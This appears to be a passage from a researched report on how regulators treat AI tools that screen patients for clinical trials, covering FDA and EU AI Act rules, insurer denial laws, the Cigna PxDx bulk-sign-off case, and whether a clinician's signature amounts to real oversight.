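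The guidance has no example of a trial-matching tool. Its closest example is software that notifies a clinician that a patient fits the approved use of a chemotherapy drug. That software is exempt if the clinician can review the basis for the conclusion. A separate FDA list, *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices*, includes apps that help patients find potentially appropriate trials. A tool that gives coordinators a list of candidates with the supporting passages therefore seems unlikely to be the FDA's main target.

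It is less clear whether other designs qualify for the exemption. A tool that reads the radiologist's report could meet the first condition, but one that reads the scan itself would fail it. The exemption also covers advice to licensed, registered or certified health professionals, which some coordinators are not. Closing rejections that nobody has read is the hardest feature to reconcile with the fourth condition, because no professional reviews the basis for them. But failing a condition matters only if the software has a medical purpose, and the guidance does not settle whether screening people for research is one.

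### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, its main provision on human oversight, requires companies that supply high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could not meet that duty by adding an approval button and assigning the reviews to any available member of staff.

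These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for a list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The 2028 date covers medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*.

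Many trial-screening tools may not fall under Article 14. The list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, but not who is eligible for a trial. A screening tool could still be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, and suppliers might argue that trial recruitment qualifies. That argument looks weaker for a product that also helps doctors choose ordinary treatment.

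A milder duty, covering AI systems generally, requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use. Teaching coordinators to recognise automation bias would be a sensible way to do this, though the trained doctors in the earlier experiment still followed wrong advice.

### Why insurers need a clinician to say no

When an insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment, the greater danger usually lies in a refusal.

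| Decision | Harm from a wrong "yes" | Harm from a wrong "no" | Answer that usually needs a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance cover | The insurer pays for care the patient doesn't need | The patient may go without treatment | No |
| Trial eligibility | The patient may get a dangerous drug | The patient loses a possible treatment | Yes |

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, follows this logic. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that the care is not medically necessary. A licensed physician or another professional competent in the clinical issue must make that decision, taking the patient's own history into account. Insurers may still automate approvals. The law does not cover every patient, because federal law generally exempts employers that fund their own health plans from state insurance rules.

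WISeR, a test programme in traditional Medicare, divides decisions similarly. Since January 2026, technology companies in six states have used AI to help review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Software can support a quick approval, but a licensed clinician must decide any refusal. The companies arrange this clinical review, and Medicare pays them a share of the spending they avert. This gives them a reason to favour refusals, so the clinician's independence matters as much as her licence.

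Trial screening can't simply copy the insurance rule, because refusals are much more common in screening. The health policy organisation KFF found that insurers offering Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, denied 6.4% of almost 50 million requests for advance approval in 2023. The Texas trial-screening system rejected 92% of its patients, so if a clinician had to review every refusal, most patients would still need a clinician's review.

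Patients who are denied insurance coverage also learn of the denial and can appeal. KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of the denials, but that insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. This shows that reconsidering denials can change many of them, though not that most denials were wrong, because the appealed cases were probably stronger than average. A patient rejected at prescreening gets neither a notice nor an appeal, which is a strong reason for hospitals to audit rejections even though no rule clearly requires it.

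### The Cigna case

A clinician can also sign off on a decision with almost no review. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system used by the US insurer Cigna. Software checked whether Cigna accepted the claimed test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch with others. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

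That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, or 1.2 seconds per claim, which is too short for anyone to open and assess a patient's file. The 43-second reviews in the MSK-MATCH test were about 36 times as long. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken 5,000 hours, or roughly 15 doctors working full-time for the two months.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost tests and did not deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment. The harm therefore differs from that of refusing an operation, but a patient could still face an unexpected bill. The software used simple matching rather than a modern language model, so the case is evidence about nominal review, not the accuracy of AI.

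Patients who sued Cigna in California in July 2023 argued that their plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that signing off the software's results in bulk did not provide one. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. A month earlier, another federal judge had allowed contract claims against UnitedHealth to proceed. Families in that case alleged that an algorithm had cut short nursing care although the policy documents said that clinical staff would decide. Both rulings show that a promise of human judgement can have legal consequences, although neither established that the allegations were true.

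Regulators have moved in the same direction. A rule in force since January 2024 requires Medicare Advantage insurers to have a physician or other suitable professional, with expertise relevant to the requested service, review any denial on grounds of medical necessity. In February 2024, Medicare officials explained that an algorithm may assist, but the decision must reflect the individual patient's circumstances. An Arizona law passed in 2025 and effective from July 2026 addresses bulk sign-off more directly by requiring a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

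### Is a signature a safeguard?

Supporters of a required signature have a good argument. A named clinician risks her licence and reputation if she approves something she hasn't checked, and she can stop a bad decision before it reaches the patient. A reviewer with time and authority can also change a lot. At Dana-Farber, research assistants withheld almost a quarter of the AI-triggered emails.

Requiring a clinician's signature also makes poor review easier to expose. The Cigna plaintiffs could argue that the company had broken a promise because their plans required a medical director to decide. If the plans had allowed software to decide alone, a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on a claim would not have breached them.

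Critics reply that a signature can protect the organisation more than the patient. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An investigator with 12 seconds per patient cannot find a heart attack that the AI missed, but because she signed the form, she can be blamed if the patient dies.

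In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies, the legal scholar Ben Green argues more broadly that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposes that institutions justify using an algorithm and show that the proposed oversight works before adopting it. The evidence on automation bias supports his doubts about human oversight.

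The critics are right that a signature is not evidence of a review. But removing the signature requirement would leave patients with less protection unless something better replaced it, and Green's test is a good candidate. Before relying on an investigator to catch missed safety exclusions, a hospital could test her with planted errors. If she caught only 6 of 20, the hospital would need to change the task, for example by having software search every cardiology document first. Only reminding her that she is responsible would change very little.

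The hospital also needs records that show whether a review was possible. Wójcik and colleagues point out that existing reporting guidelines mainly cover studies of AI itself, and can miss tools that influence a trial indirectly by producing prescreening lists. They propose that an inspector should be able to reconstruct any decision the AI influenced. For Mrs. Novak, that would mean keeping the model version, the passages it retrieved, its answer on each criterion, the documents the investigator opened, and the investigator's reason for agreeing or disagreeing. The hospital should also record how many cases it gave the investigator and how much time it allowed. If the investigator had 100 patients to confirm in 20 minutes, the managers who set that schedule should share responsibility for anything missed.
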